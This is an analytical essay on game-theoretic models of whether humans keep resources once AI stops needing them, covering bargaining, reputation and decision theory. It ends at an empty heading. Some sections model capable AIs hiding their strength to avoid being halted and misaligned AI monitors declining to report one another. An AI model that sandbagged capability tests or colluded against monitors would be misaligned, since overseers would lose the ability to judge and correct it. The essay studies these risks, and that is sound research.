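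Grace is right that weakness alone doesn't make a creature useless, since ants can do things that we can't. But she accepts that humans may eventually have no such advantage over AIs. She adds that even an unskilled creature can be useful by getting out of the way. For example, we might give ants honey to leave the house if that were easier than killing them. An AI might similarly pay humans to move off land it wanted. It would pay no more than it would cost to remove them by force, and that cost would fall as the AI became stronger.

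An AI that can talk to people could also persuade them to accept bad deals. Standard models of trade assume that each side agrees only to what benefits it, but people make predictable mistakes, and an AI might know which ones. It could offer a farmer a lifetime of entertainment for his land, and he might accept gladly and regret it within a year. Banning theft would not prevent this. Preventing it would require working out which trades are good for people, even when they misjudge this themselves. That is a large part of giving an AI the right goals, which trade was supposed to make unnecessary.

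## A bargaining model of what humans keep as AI stops needing them

An AI that trades with humans instead of robbing them may still leave them with very little. The basic model shows when a strong agent gains by taking, but not how the two sides would divide what they produce together. Mohseni models this division as a bargain and asks whether it would leave humans better or worse off than before AI. DiGiovanni notes in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that Schelling used "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including lawsuits and diplomacy.

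### Two baselines

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two equally skilled and fully informed bargainers should each expect to gain. He assumed that they would never accept a deal if another was better for both, that they would gain equally if their positions were symmetrical, and that removing deals they would not have chosen would not change the outcome. The only rule that satisfies all three assumptions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two gains. Each side's gain is measured from its *disagreement point*, what it gets if they reach no agreement.

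In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because keeping it would make the gains 14 and 4 and lower the product to 56.

Bargainers who can pay each other in money split the gain equally. Suppose the lettuce farmer can't enforce the agreed price, so he and the buyer have to bargain on harvest day. She can resell the crop for 15,000 dollars, and without a deal it rots, so each of them gets 7,500. If the supermarket chain had never come to the district, he would have grown onions and sold them for 9,000. That is his *no-interaction baseline*, what he would have if she did not exist. The deal is peaceful, and no other deal would be better for both of them,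 but it leaves him 1,500 dollars worse off than if they had never met.

The farmer's disagreement point is low because he planted lettuce. A strong agent can also lower the weak one's disagreement point directly, for instance by buying up the land it lives on. Nash's first theory excluded this by assuming that neither side could affect the other without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to threats, but still assumed that the two sides could enforce any agreement they made.

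A threat strengthens your position only if carrying it out would raise the other side's losses from conflict by a larger proportion than your own, as the economist John Harsanyi explains in a seminar on Nash's work published by the Nobel Prize (2017). If humans would lose 10 from conflict and an AI would lose 100, a threat that raised these losses to 30 and 200 would weaken the humans' position.

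Philosophers who base morality on rational agreement disagree about which baseline to use. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) argues that bargaining is fair only if neither side has improved its starting position by making the other worse off. He thinks cooperation without this constraint tends to be unstable and to depend on things like unequal technology. *Getting the Baseline Right* (2016) replies that a rational party compares a deal with what would happen without an agreement, not with what would have happened if the two sides had never met. Mohseni needs both baselines. What would happen without an agreement (the disagreement point) determines which deal the two sides reach, and comparing that deal with no interaction shows whether it has made humans worse off.

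### The parts of the model

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide a stock of resources such as land and energy. The table lists the model's quantities. Mohseni writes h and g, the two losses from conflict, as δ and γ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The share of the resources that humans get |
| n | The share they need to be as well off as before AI |
| m | The smallest share with which they keep supplying what the AI needs from them |
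| κ | Capability: what the AI could produce with all the resources and human help |
| θ | Independence: the fraction of that output it could produce without humans |
| h | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if there is no deal |
| g | The cost humans can impose on the AI if there is no deal, as a fraction of κ |
| p | The AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |
| α | Alignment: the weight the AI gives to the human payoff, from 0 to 1 |

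As long as humans get at least m, the AI produces κ(1 − x). If they get less, it produces only θ times as much. Its own payoff is

(1 − α) × output + α × human payoff.

In Mohseni's worked examples, the human payoff is 1 − e^(−x/n), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. At x = n it equals about 0.632, the humans' baseline. Without a deal, humans get 0.632(1 − h), and an AI that cares nothing for them gets κ(θ − g). The two sides agree on the share that maximises

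(human gain)^(1 − p) × (AI gain)^p.

Setting p at one half gives Nash's original rule.

### Leverage without care

An AI with α = 0 prefers a deal only if κ(1 − x) is more than κ(θ − g), which means that x must be less than 1 − θ + g. Humans are better off than before AI only if x is more than n. A deal can therefore satisfy both sides and leave humans above their baseline only if

n < (1 − θ) + g.

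The first term on the right is the AI's dependence on humans, and the second is the loss humans can impose on it. Together they make up the humans' *leverage*. The AI's capability cancels out because it raises the AI's output by the same proportion with or without a deal.

Suppose humans need a tenth of the resources. An AI that could produce 80 per cent of its output without human help would give up as much as a fifth of the resources to keep that help. One that could produce 95 per cent without it would give up at most a twentieth, which is not enough for humans unless they could also destroy more than 5 per cent of the AI's potential output.

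Once the AI is fully independent, only g is left. Mohseni does not count a relationship based on g alone as mutualism, because the AI would do better if humans did not exist. This leverage also shrinks as the AI's capability grows, unless the humans' ability to do damage grows too. If they can always destroy 20 units of output, g is 0.2 at a capability of 100 and 0.02 at 1,000. With n = 0.1, the threat stops being large enough at a capability of 200.

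In the formula, the AI gets all the resources if bargaining fails. If humans could defend some of their land, the AI would get less without a deal, which would have the same effect as a higher g.

### Bargaining power and competing suppliers

Leverage makes a good deal possible, but the AI's bargaining power can still push humans below their baseline. The table shows the human payoff when the AI does not care about humans and they cannot impose any cost on it (g = 0). It assumes that humans need a tenth of the resources (n = 0.1), would keep working for a fiftieth (m = 0.02), and would lose half their baseline without a deal (h = 0.5). Humans are better off than before AI only where the payoff is above 0.63.

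| Independence θ | Human payoff at p = 0.5 | Human payoff at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With p = 0.9, humans fall slightly below their baseline even when the AI could produce only a fifth of its output without them. As p approaches 1, the AI gives humans only enough to make them accept and keep working. In this example, that is 0.32, half of what they had before, even if the AI could produce nothing alone. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. Humans had enough leverage for a good deal in 62 per cent of them but got one from an AI that didn't care about them in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and don't measure how likely each outcome is.

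Competition among AIs for human help raises the humans' share, but only to 1 − θ, the whole value of their help. Competition among humans lowers it. If several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, the AI will reject any group that asks for more than its disagreement payoff and deal with one that asks for less. All the groups end up with their disagreement payoffs, however much the AI depends on their help.

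Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something the AI cannot buy elsewhere, such as computer chips. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls such an input and stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until θ reaches 0.92. Everyone else needs an AI with an α of 0.81 to stay above their baseline when θ is only 0.5. This is because Mohseni gives the majority less bargaining power and a higher cost of conflict. With the elite's parameter values, the majority would need no care at θ = 0.5 either. But the different values seem reasonable, since the majority have nothing scarce to withhold.

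### How much an independent AI has to care

Suppose now that θ is 1 and g is 0, so humans have no leverage. Leaving them the share n costs the AI κn units of output and gives humans a payoff of 0.632. The AI's concern for them has to outweigh the lost output, so α must be at least

κn/(κn + 0.632).

This lower bound holds whatever rule the two sides use to divide the gains. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the requirement is higher, because the AI alone decides how much to give. It stops giving once a little more of the resources would be worth more to it than to humans, after weighting by α. The last column of the table shows the α at which it stops at exactly n.

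| Capability κ | Share humans need, n | Lower bound on α | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

In the first three rows, humans are ten times as productive as before AI, so a tenth of the resources is enough for their old standard of living. Their productivity then stays constant while the AI becomes more capable. In the last two rows, their productivity grows in step with the AI's capability, and the requirement does not rise.

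The α of 0.99 depends partly on units, so it doesn't necessarily mean near-perfect alignment. The human payoff can never exceed 1, while the AI's output can reach 1,000. In each of the first three rows, the AI must value the humans' old standard of living at least as much as a tenth of its maximum output. The required α rises with capability because Mohseni assumes an insatiable goal, for which every extra unit of output counts as much as the last, while the AI's concern for humans does not grow. If the AI's maximum output always counted as 1, the lower bound on α would be about 0.14 at every level of capability.

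Mohseni tested both assumptions. About 42 per cent of the combinations required an α of 0.9 or more when the value of the goals grew with capability, and none did when it did not grow. So whether alignment must become almost perfect depends on how an AI's concern for people compares with its other aims as it becomes more capable, which would depend on its training.

Training might also make an AI care about something that only resembles human welfare, such as a satisfaction score. If the score changes by only half as much as the real human payoff, an AI with an α of 0.9 will bargain like one with an α of about 0.82.

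### Hidden capability and the decision to halt

Humans who foresee a bad bargain might stop AI development while they still can. Because of the commitment problem, they might do so even when a later deal would have been better for both sides. In an example Mohseni gives, moderate care by the AI makes such halts more common, because a fairly caring AI gives humans such a good deal at first that they don't want to risk losing it. These halts occur in 65 per cent of the later situations if α is 0, in 86 per cent if it is 0.8, and in none if it is at least 0.998.

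Humans need to know how capable an AI is to decide when to halt it. Suppose they gain 10 by letting a weak AI continue, gain 20 with a capable aligned one, and lose 50 with a capable misaligned one. If half of all capable AIs are misaligned, humans lose 15 on average by letting a capable AI continue, so they halt any they recognise. Suppose also that an AI gains 10 if it continues, loses 1 by pretending to be weak, and is exposed by tests 30 per cent of the time when it pretends. A capable AI that pretends then gains 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 on average, while an honest one is halted and gets nothing. Humans still let AIs with low scores continue if less than about 49 per cent of all AIs are capable.

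In this game the capable aligned AI also hides its strength, since it wants to continue and humans would benefit if it did. Pretending to be weak is therefore not evidence that an AI is misaligned. Mohseni cites experiments in which researchers got language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests, so the behaviour is possible. But the result for aligned AIs assumes that they care only about human welfare. An AI that also cared about being honest, or about letting humans decide, might reveal its strength and accept being halted.

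Mohseni concludes that humans should not base the decision to halt on capability alone, because such a rule gives every capable AI a reason to hide its strength.

### Selection among AIs

The model so far assumes a single AI with fixed goals. But developers copy, modify and retire many versions, and Mohseni asks what happens if those that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose aligned AIs leave a tenth of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch some of the misaligned AIs and confiscate half their resources. If they catch 90 per cent, a misaligned AI loses 45 per cent on average, so it grows more slowly than an aligned one. If they catch fewer than 20 per cent, the average loss is less than the tenth that aligned AIs give away, and the misaligned AIs take over.

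The situation is less stable if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, because misaligned monitors don't report anyone. As the misaligned share z grows, the chance of catching a misaligned AI falls from 0.9 to 0.9(1 − z). The two kinds then grow equally fast at a tipping point of

z = 1 − 0.1/(0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.78.

The misaligned AIs die out below this tipping point and take over above it. If the monitors could catch only 30 per cent to begin with, perhaps because more capable AIs hide better, the tipping point would be 0.33. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor.

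A few very caring AIs would not solve the problem. If several AIs care about humans, each would rather another one provided for them, so an AI gives only when every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. The generous AIs then grow more slowly than the rest and end up with little to give.

In one of Mohseni's simulations, four-fifths of the AIs start with an α of at least 0.99. As capability rises from 1 to 1,000, the AIs become more independent and better at bargaining. If the mix of AIs stays the same, the average human payoff drops below the baseline at a capability of about 180. Under the fastest selection, it drops below the baseline at a capability of about 7, only slightly later than if none of the AIs had cared about humans.

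These figures depend on how strongly selection favours AIs that keep resources for themselves. At present, developers choose which AIs to copy, so selection is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. Mohseni accounts for this by treating a developer's decision to retire a misaligned AI as a sanction. The danger would then come from developers who failed to notice the misalignment, or who noticed it and kept the AI because it made money.

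### What the model assumes

Mohseni proves that humans need enough leverage or an AI that cares about them, but assumes that they will lose their leverage. In the model, as the AI becomes more capable, it also becomes more independent, harder to hurt and better at bargaining, while conflict harms humans more. Mohseni also assumes that the AI's goal is insatiable and that AIs that keep more spread faster.

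Economists disagree about how independent AI will become. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share* explains two scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. If the complexity of useful tasks has a limit, AI eventually automates all of them and wages' share of income collapses. If it has no limit, humans keep their share, at least initially. The second scenario would keep θ below 1, though humans would also need the remaining work to be worth more than the share n.

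Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI systems still need humans, as well as how capable the systems are. This would give useful warning if dependence declined steadily, but dependence might fall suddenly. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that employ both humans and AIs can replace their human workers gradually. But if the economy has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, a small improvement in AI can eliminate all the human-only firms at once.

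The model also assumes that conflict makes humans worse off. If an AI could get everything it wanted without affecting what humans have, h would be 0 and humans would keep their old standard of living without a deal. Mohseni accepts this, but points out that h can be above 0 without a war, because the AI only has to outbid people for land and energy.

### Cheap humans and binding laws

Growth might shrink the share of resources that humans need to a tiny fraction, as Barnett expects. The last two rows of the earlier table show that growth does reduce how aligned an AI must be for humans to keep what they need. But even if humans needed only a millionth of all resources, an AI with an insatiable goal, no care for humans and nothing to fear would still take it. Mohseni also doubts that the share humans need can keep falling as fast as an AI's uses for resources grow, since people need some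 land, food and energy however good their technology is.

People may also want the power to correct the AI, as well as a comfortable life. Keeping them satisfied then means the AI gives up some of its own goal, because they might use this power to change what it does. In Mohseni's model, the AI needs some concern for humans to do this, even if its goal is satiable, and it needs more if humans are more likely to correct it.

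A second objection is that laws will protect humans whatever AIs care about. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers fears of human disempowerment by saying that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. If AI remains a tool, this protection depends on the people who control it, and Mohseni's α measures how much they care about everyone else. If AIs act for themselves, a vote protects humans only while something makes the AIs respect the result.

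In *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that while robots are not much more capable than humans, we should mainly want them to be peaceful, law-abiding and productive. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares humans in the later period, when robots are far more capable, to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether the country respects their property. Hanson expects humans to be safe if robots keep the peace with humans through the same law that robots use among themselves. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* borrows a similar comparison, of future humans to a landowning aristocracy living off the work of AIs.

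Mohseni replies that if laws are to bind AIs after humans have lost their leverage, something must enforce them. The enforcer would be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about humans, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. But this leaves out a possibility that Hanson's argument suggests. AIs that care nothing for humans might still protect human property because each fears that confiscating it would weaken its own property rights. In the model, this risk is a cost of conflict, g, that comes from other AIs instead of from humans.

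With a fully independent AI, humans stay above their baseline if and only if g is larger than n. If humans need a tenth of the resources, the AI would have to lose more than a tenth of its potential output by expropriating them, and a bad precedent is unlikely to do that much damage. If they need only a millionth, even a slight risk to the AI's own property could be enough. Humans are therefore safer when they need few resources and the same laws protect their property and the AI's than when only one of these is true. This protection fails if AIs can agree on a law that protects only their own property.

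## Observers, reputation and the prospect of meeting someone stronger

The basic model leaves out third parties. They can make cooperation rational even if the victim is powerless, because a strong agent that exploits one party may lose its dealings with others, which lowers v, its payoff in later rounds. For example, an AI that respects human property for fear of setting a bad precedent is reacting to other AIs rather than to humans.

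Suppose the supermarket buyer deals with ten lettuce farmers and makes 5,000 dollars a year from each when she pays the agreed price. She can gain 6,000 more by cheating one who has nowhere else to sell. If the other nine hear about it and refuse to sell to her next year, she loses 45,000, worth 40,500 today at δ = 0.9. She therefore does better by paying him if the chance that the others will find out is more than about 15 per cent.

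But she could cheat all ten at once. She would gain 60,000, while a year without lettuce would cost her only 45,000 in today's terms. To deter her, the farmers would have to stay away for two years, which would cost her 85,500. An AI strong enough to take from all of humanity at once would be in a similar position, so a human boycott might come too late to matter.

The nine farmers have a selfish reason to avoid a buyer who might cheat them next. Observers who are safe from her have no such reason, and if punishing her means giving something up, each would rather leave it to someone else. A community can solve this by also punishing those who don't punish cheats, but its members then need to know a lot about each other.

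*Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies a large population whose members meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Players can see what their current partner did in the past but not what the partner's earlier opponents had done, so they can't tell a bully from someone who refused to help a bully. Clark and his co-authors find that cooperation is impossible in a strict equilibrium, where anyone who deviates does worse, if players gain more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. This is true of the two neighbouring farmers, since each gains 2 by staying home if the neighbour helps and 1 if not. Cooperation also fails if players can erase their records, because an offender could then pass for a newcomer.

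### A rule that protects the helpless

Philosophers have studied a closely related problem. On one view, the rules of justice are those that self-interested people follow because everyone who follows them benefits. The *vulnerability objection* is that such rules would give nothing to people who can neither contribute nor retaliate, like Hume's weaker creatures. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) replies with a model called the Provider-Recipient game, which he develops further in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019).

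Members of a community meet in pairs, with new partners each round and no known last round. In each pair, a provider produces a good and offers the recipient a share. An active recipient can reject the offer, which destroys the good for both. An inactive recipient, who might be ill or injured, can only take what the provider gives. Roles are random in each round.

In *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Eriksson (2022) describes the strategy that protects inactive recipients. Everyone starts innocent, and anyone who offers an innocent person less than half becomes guilty. Providers offer half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer from a guilty one.

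To see why people might follow this strategy, suppose a whole good is worth 1 to whoever gets it and half a good is worth 0.71, the square root of one half, so the first half is worth more than the second, as with food. Suppose also that everyone is the provider in half of the rounds and that a fifth of recipients are inactive.

| What providers do | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Share with everyone | 0.71 |
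| Share only with active recipients | 0.67 |
| Share with nobody | 0.50 |

Sharing with everyone works like insurance, because each person will sometimes be inactive. A provider who meets an inactive recipient is still tempted to keep the whole good. In the notation of the basic model, sharing gives him c = 0.71 and keeping everything gives him t = 1. Once guilty, he gets nothing as a recipient, and as a provider he benefits only when he meets an inactive recipient, which happens in a tenth of all rounds. So v is 0.1, and sharing is the better choice if

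δ ≥ (t − c)/(t − v) = (1 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.33.

The person he is tempted to neglect could never punish him, but others do it for them.

As Eriksson describes the threat, only stingy offers make anyone guilty, so an active recipient would gain by accepting a generous offer from a guilty provider. The threat to reject such offers is credible only if accepting one also makes the recipient guilty. Even then, the recipient will turn down half a good only if δ is at least 0.54.

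### One equilibrium among many

Eriksson accepts that self-interested people could share with those who are temporarily helpless, and that how often people are inactive can vary. She cites Vanderschraaf's result that a provider whose recipients are always inactive still gains from universal sharing if the provider is also inactive more than 29.29 per cent of the time. The square-root payoffs give the same figure for someone who is always either a provider or inactive. Universal sharing gives them 0.71 in every round, while keeping everything gives them 1 when they provide and 0 when they are inactive.

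Eriksson's objection concerns people who are always inactive, meaning they can never provide. If the others can identify these people, they can stop sharing with them. Suppose one recipient in ten is always inactive. Providers would then average 0.72 if they excluded such people and 0.71 if they included them. No provider could gain by excluding them on his own, because the others would punish him, but all the providers would gain by changing the rule together. Eriksson points out that the right system of punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, so Vanderschraaf still has to explain why self-interested people would choose a system that includes those who can never provide.

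Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, makes a similar point with a game based on British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker fell ill, the others took up a collection. In his model, one worker chosen at random is ill in each round. Workers who fail to make a required contribution lose their good standing, and with it their claim to help, until they next make one. The group can also include a few people who can never contribute, if it treats them as always in good standing. This rule is stable if the game is unlikely to end soon.

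Suppose there are ten workers, and each contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the person who is ill. If two of the ten can never contribute, each of the others gains 1.2 a round on average by including them and 1.4 by excluding them. If seven can never contribute, the other three lose 0.3 a round by including them and would do better without the scheme.

Sugden denies that including the vulnerable is mutually advantageous, because someone who could give aid would never make a mutual-aid deal with someone who could not. But he thinks it might still happen, because people used to the rule "everyone who is well should contribute" could easily come to add "if they can", or might think it inhumane to leave anyone out. Once the rule exists, self-interest helps keep it in place. This plausibly explains how humans came to protect each other, but it relies on feelings that an AI might not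 have.

Von Platz (2022) argues in *The silver bullet* that Vanderschraaf's game misses the point of the objection, because it shows that mutual advantage can protect the vulnerable in some situations, whereas justice requires basic concern for them in all relevant situations. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, distinguishes the claims that mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. An example like Vanderschraaf's is enough to answer only the first. Van Schoelandt thinks a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice. To predict what AIs would do, we need to know how probable protection is, which the game doesn't show.

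Vanderschraaf worries that his theory includes too much. Once a community stops requiring its members to contribute, he argues, its rules might also protect embryos and some nonhuman creatures. But a community of AIs could just as well settle on rules that protect only AIs.

### A chain of ever stronger civilizations

The providers share because they will sometimes be helpless themselves. A superintelligence will never be helpless against humans, but it might meet something stronger.

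Suppose each civilization in a chain meets a much weaker one and may later meet a much stronger one. The stronger party gets 3 by exploiting the weaker and 2 by cooperating, while the weaker gets 0 if exploited and 2 otherwise. The weaker party cannot retaliate. If all exploit, a civilization in the middle of the chain gets 3 as the stronger party and 0 as the weaker, for a total of 3. If all cooperate, it gets 2 from each meeting, for a total of 4.

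Universal exploitation is an equilibrium, because a civilization has no reason to forgo the extra 1 from exploiting a weaker one if it expects a stronger one to exploit it anyway. Universal cooperation can also be an equilibrium if each civilization spares those that have behaved well and exploits those that have not. Let a be the chance of meeting a stronger civilization, and let δ be the discount factor for the time until that meeting. Cooperating is worth 2 + 2aδ and exploiting is worth 3, so cooperation is an equilibrium if aδ is at least 1/2.

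The prospect of meeting someone stronger deters exploitation only if observers excuse the exploitation of an exploiter. Suppose B has exploited A and now meets the stronger C, which is nearly certain to meet D soon afterwards. If D only checks whether C was kind, C gets about 4 by sparing B and 3 by exploiting it. C therefore spares B, so B had nothing to fear when it exploited A. If D excuses C for exploiting an exploiter, C gets about 5 by exploiting B, which gives B a reason to spare A. But D then has to know what B did to A as well as what C did to B, and the players studied by Clark and colleagues lack that kind of information.

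Cooperation also requires that no civilization be sure it is the strongest. One that was sure would exploit any other it met. If the others knew this, the second-strongest could expect to be exploited however well it behaved, so it would have no reason to behave well. By backward induction, the same would be true of each weaker civilization in turn, and none would cooperate.

With the payoffs above, a civilization needs at least an even chance of meeting a stronger one before it has reason to cooperate. A much smaller chance might be enough for an AI, because it could spare humans by leaving them a millionth of its resources, while a stronger civilization could take everything it has. Suppose the AI has a one-in-a-hundred chance of meeting such a civilization, and that sparing humans raises its chance of mercy by one in a thousand. Without discounting, sparing them saves it a hundred-thousandth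 of its resources on average, ten times what it gives up.

However, nobody knows whether sparing humans would raise the AI's chance of mercy. The stronger civilization might not care, or it might think better of an AI that had used every resource. The meeting could also be far off, so discounting matters. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 a year, a payoff in 200 years is worth less than a billionth of the same payoff today. The argument is strongest for a very patient AI with a specific reason to think stronger agents reward kindness to the weak. Some versions don't require the AI ever to meet those agents, but they need a different decision theory.

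### A simulation with unequal power and death

A simulation of a repeated prisoner's dilemma gives some support to the idea that punishing aggressors pays. Players' points affect the payoffs, so players with more points have more power, and a player whose points fall to zero dies. Anyone who defects first against a player who is not already an aggressor gets the label "aggressor", which other players can see.

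| Strategy | How it plays |
|---|---|
| Avenger | Follows Grim, and also retaliates against aggressors that attacked someone else |
| Enforcer | Follows tit-for-tat, but opens by defecting against aggressors |
| Opportunist | Defects when it is the stronger player and otherwise follows tit-for-tat |

The default settings have 150 players, 60 of whom never defect first against a non-aggressor. On average, about a quarter of those 60 survive 200 rounds, compared with less than 1 per cent of the other players. In a contest between 50 Avengers and 50 Opportunists, about 25 Avengers survive on average and no Opportunists do.

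Without Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes outlives everyone else. Enforcers alone don't prevent this, perhaps because tit-for-tat lets an aggressor make peace by cooperating again. In another version, alliances replace the public label, so a player who attacks someone becomes an enemy of all the victim's allies. Even if the others blame the victim for half of all first attacks, the cooperative players win most of the time, though slightly fewer of them survive.

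An AI that cooperated with its equals and exploited humans would play much like an Opportunist. Opportunists lose in the simulation because the other players can kill them by acting together. Avengers would not deter a superintelligence they couldn't hurt, however many there were. The programmer also chose the strategies and how many players followed each, so the survival rates can't be used to estimate how many AIs would be Avengers. Even when the cooperative players win, most of them die under the default settings.

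By contrast, *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* uses evolutionary game theory and simulations and finds that cooperation declines as the power gap grows. This holds in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift and each would rather clear it alone than stay stuck. Strategies that take relative power into account have an advantage in the repeated snowdrift game but not in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. These findings are compatible with the previous study's because they concern direct reciprocity, in which players respond to how their own partner treated them. Unequal power can weaken punishment by victims while leaving outsiders able to punish.

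### Would other AIs protect humans?

The most likely outsiders are other AIs, since humans could no longer punish a superintelligence and nobody has found any aliens. But the first AI to become powerful enough might disable its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race in which a second AI survives only if it can catch up and prepare a defence before the first has prepared an attack. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. A rival that is 15 days behind is ready after 18 days and survives, while one that is 60 days behind does not. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that the lag and the time needed for a defence will each probably be longer than the time needed for an attack, which would leave only one AI, with no peers to judge it.

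They still think humans would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. If each AI had a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single AI would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population would. Humans might also gain some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The main danger they see is that humans might be caught in long wars between AIs.

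If each of twenty AIs had a 10 per cent chance of sharing our values, and their values were independent, the chance that at least one shared ours would be about 88 per cent. But their values probably wouldn't be independent, because companies train their AIs in similar ways and could make the same mistake in all of them. If all twenty had the same values, the chance would be only 10 per cent.

If a few AIs cared about humans, they could support us from their own resources, and the other AIs would only have to respect those AIs' property. An AI that harmed humans would then risk retaliation from a member of its own community. This is probably the best way for humans to benefit from a balance of power among AIs, but it works only if some powerful AI cares about us.

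AIs that don't care about humans would have less reason to punish an AI that exploits humans. If a buyer cheats one of the ten farmers who supply her, the other nine learn that she might cheat them too, because they are just as weak. A bank that could easily sue her learns much less, especially if she has always repaid banks. Similarly, an AI that exploits only those who can't retaliate gives its equals little reason to fear it.

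Yudkowsky expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. One reason is that they could verify each other's promises by examining code, as FairBot does, while humans could neither check an AI this way nor let one check them. In Vanderschraaf's game, fully independent AIs would be the providers, and humans would be permanently inactive and very easy to identify. AIs that excluded us could keep what they would otherwise have shared with us.

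However, an agreement to exclude the weak could worry the weaker AIs. If twenty AIs can agree to take what humans own, nineteen of them can later do the same to the weakest. That AI might therefore want a rule that protects everyone, including humans. But the stronger AIs might not share its fear, and all twenty could instead agree on a rule that protects only AIs.

Such a rule would be more stable if the line between AIs and humans were the obvious place to stop. Vanderschraaf says in *Strategic Justice* that human communities would probably limit membership to humans because that boundary is so noticeable, and AIs might limit membership to AIs for the same reason. But if each new generation of AIs is far more capable than the last, the line between new AIs and old ones could become just as noticeable. An AI that expected to fall behind would then have reason to want a rule that protects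 the weak in general.

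## Non-causal decision theory and the possibility of being in a simulation

In a chain of ever stronger civilizations, each has reason to spare the weaker ones if a stronger one might later learn how it treated them. Some people think a strong agent could have a similar reason even if nobody ever found out. They rely on a *non-causal decision theory*, in which an agent considers both what its choice causes and what it implies about similar agents.

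### Playing against a copy

Suppose the two neighbouring farmers are exact copies of each other and decide just once, without communicating, whether to help with the other's harvest. Staying home is still the dominant strategy, because a farmer who stays home gets 5 instead of 3 if the other helps, and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. But copies make the same choice, so each farmer gets 3 if they both help and 1 if they both stay home.

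According to causal decision theory, a farmer should stay home, because his choice has no effect on his copy's. According to evidential decision theory, the simplest non-causal theory, he should help, because helping would be evidence that his copy is helping too. This reasoning can apply even if the neighbour isn't an exact copy. If the two make the same choice with probability y, helping is worth 3y and staying home is worth y + 5(1 − y), so helping is better if y is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

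Causal decision theorists object that an action can be good news without causing a good result. Suppose a gene causes both a love of coffee and an illness, and coffee itself is harmless. Giving up coffee might be good news about your genes, but it wouldn't make you healthier. Defenders of non-causal theories can answer that the farmers' choices match because both come from the same reasoning, which is a closer link than a shared gene.

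In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation *superrationality*. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts one of Hofstadter's games. Twenty people who think alike each choose between keeping 5 dollars and giving 2 dollars to each of the other nineteen. If all keep the money, each gets 5 dollars, and if all give, each gets 38. With so many players, even a weak correlation between their choices can make giving the better option. Giving is better if it raises the probability that each of the others gives by more than about 13 percentage points, since 13 per cent of 38 dollars is about the 5 dollars that a giver gives up.

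### Helping agents that cannot help back

Oesterheld extends this to agents too far apart ever to interact or see what the other does. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains agents who reason as we do but have different goals. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and little suffering is left where you live. You can advance your own goal by 1, or advance the goals of distant agents who care about art or science by 100. Some of them may face the reverse choice, in worlds full of art and suffering. Helping them is evidence that they are helping you.

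Since nobody is repaying anybody, the agents you help don't have to be the ones who help you. Oesterheld illustrates this with a ladder of players who think alike. Each can keep 2 dollars or give 5 dollars to the next player down, and nobody can give to the player above. If the players don't know their positions, giving is the better choice, because the player above has probably reasoned the same way. With 100 players, each gets 4.95 dollars on average if all give and 2 dollars if all keep.

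Cooperation can collapse if the players know their positions. The player at the top has nobody above her and keeps the money, so by backward induction everyone below her keeps it too, as in the chain of civilizations. An *updateless* agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its position, so it gives even at the top. But a player who learns that she is at the top before becoming updateless has nothing to gain by becoming so.

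The players on the ladder could be civilizations of unequal power. Oesterheld imagines a civilization meeting a much more primitive one for the first time. Its leader's advisers recommend destroying the weaker civilization and using its resources. Most civilizations hide, so nobody knows which is the strongest. Oesterheld thinks the leader has good reason to refuse if the decisions of different civilizations are closely enough correlated. He adds that civilizations might hide partly to preserve this ignorance, because one that knew it was the strongest might have no reason to be kind.

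### Does this protect humans?

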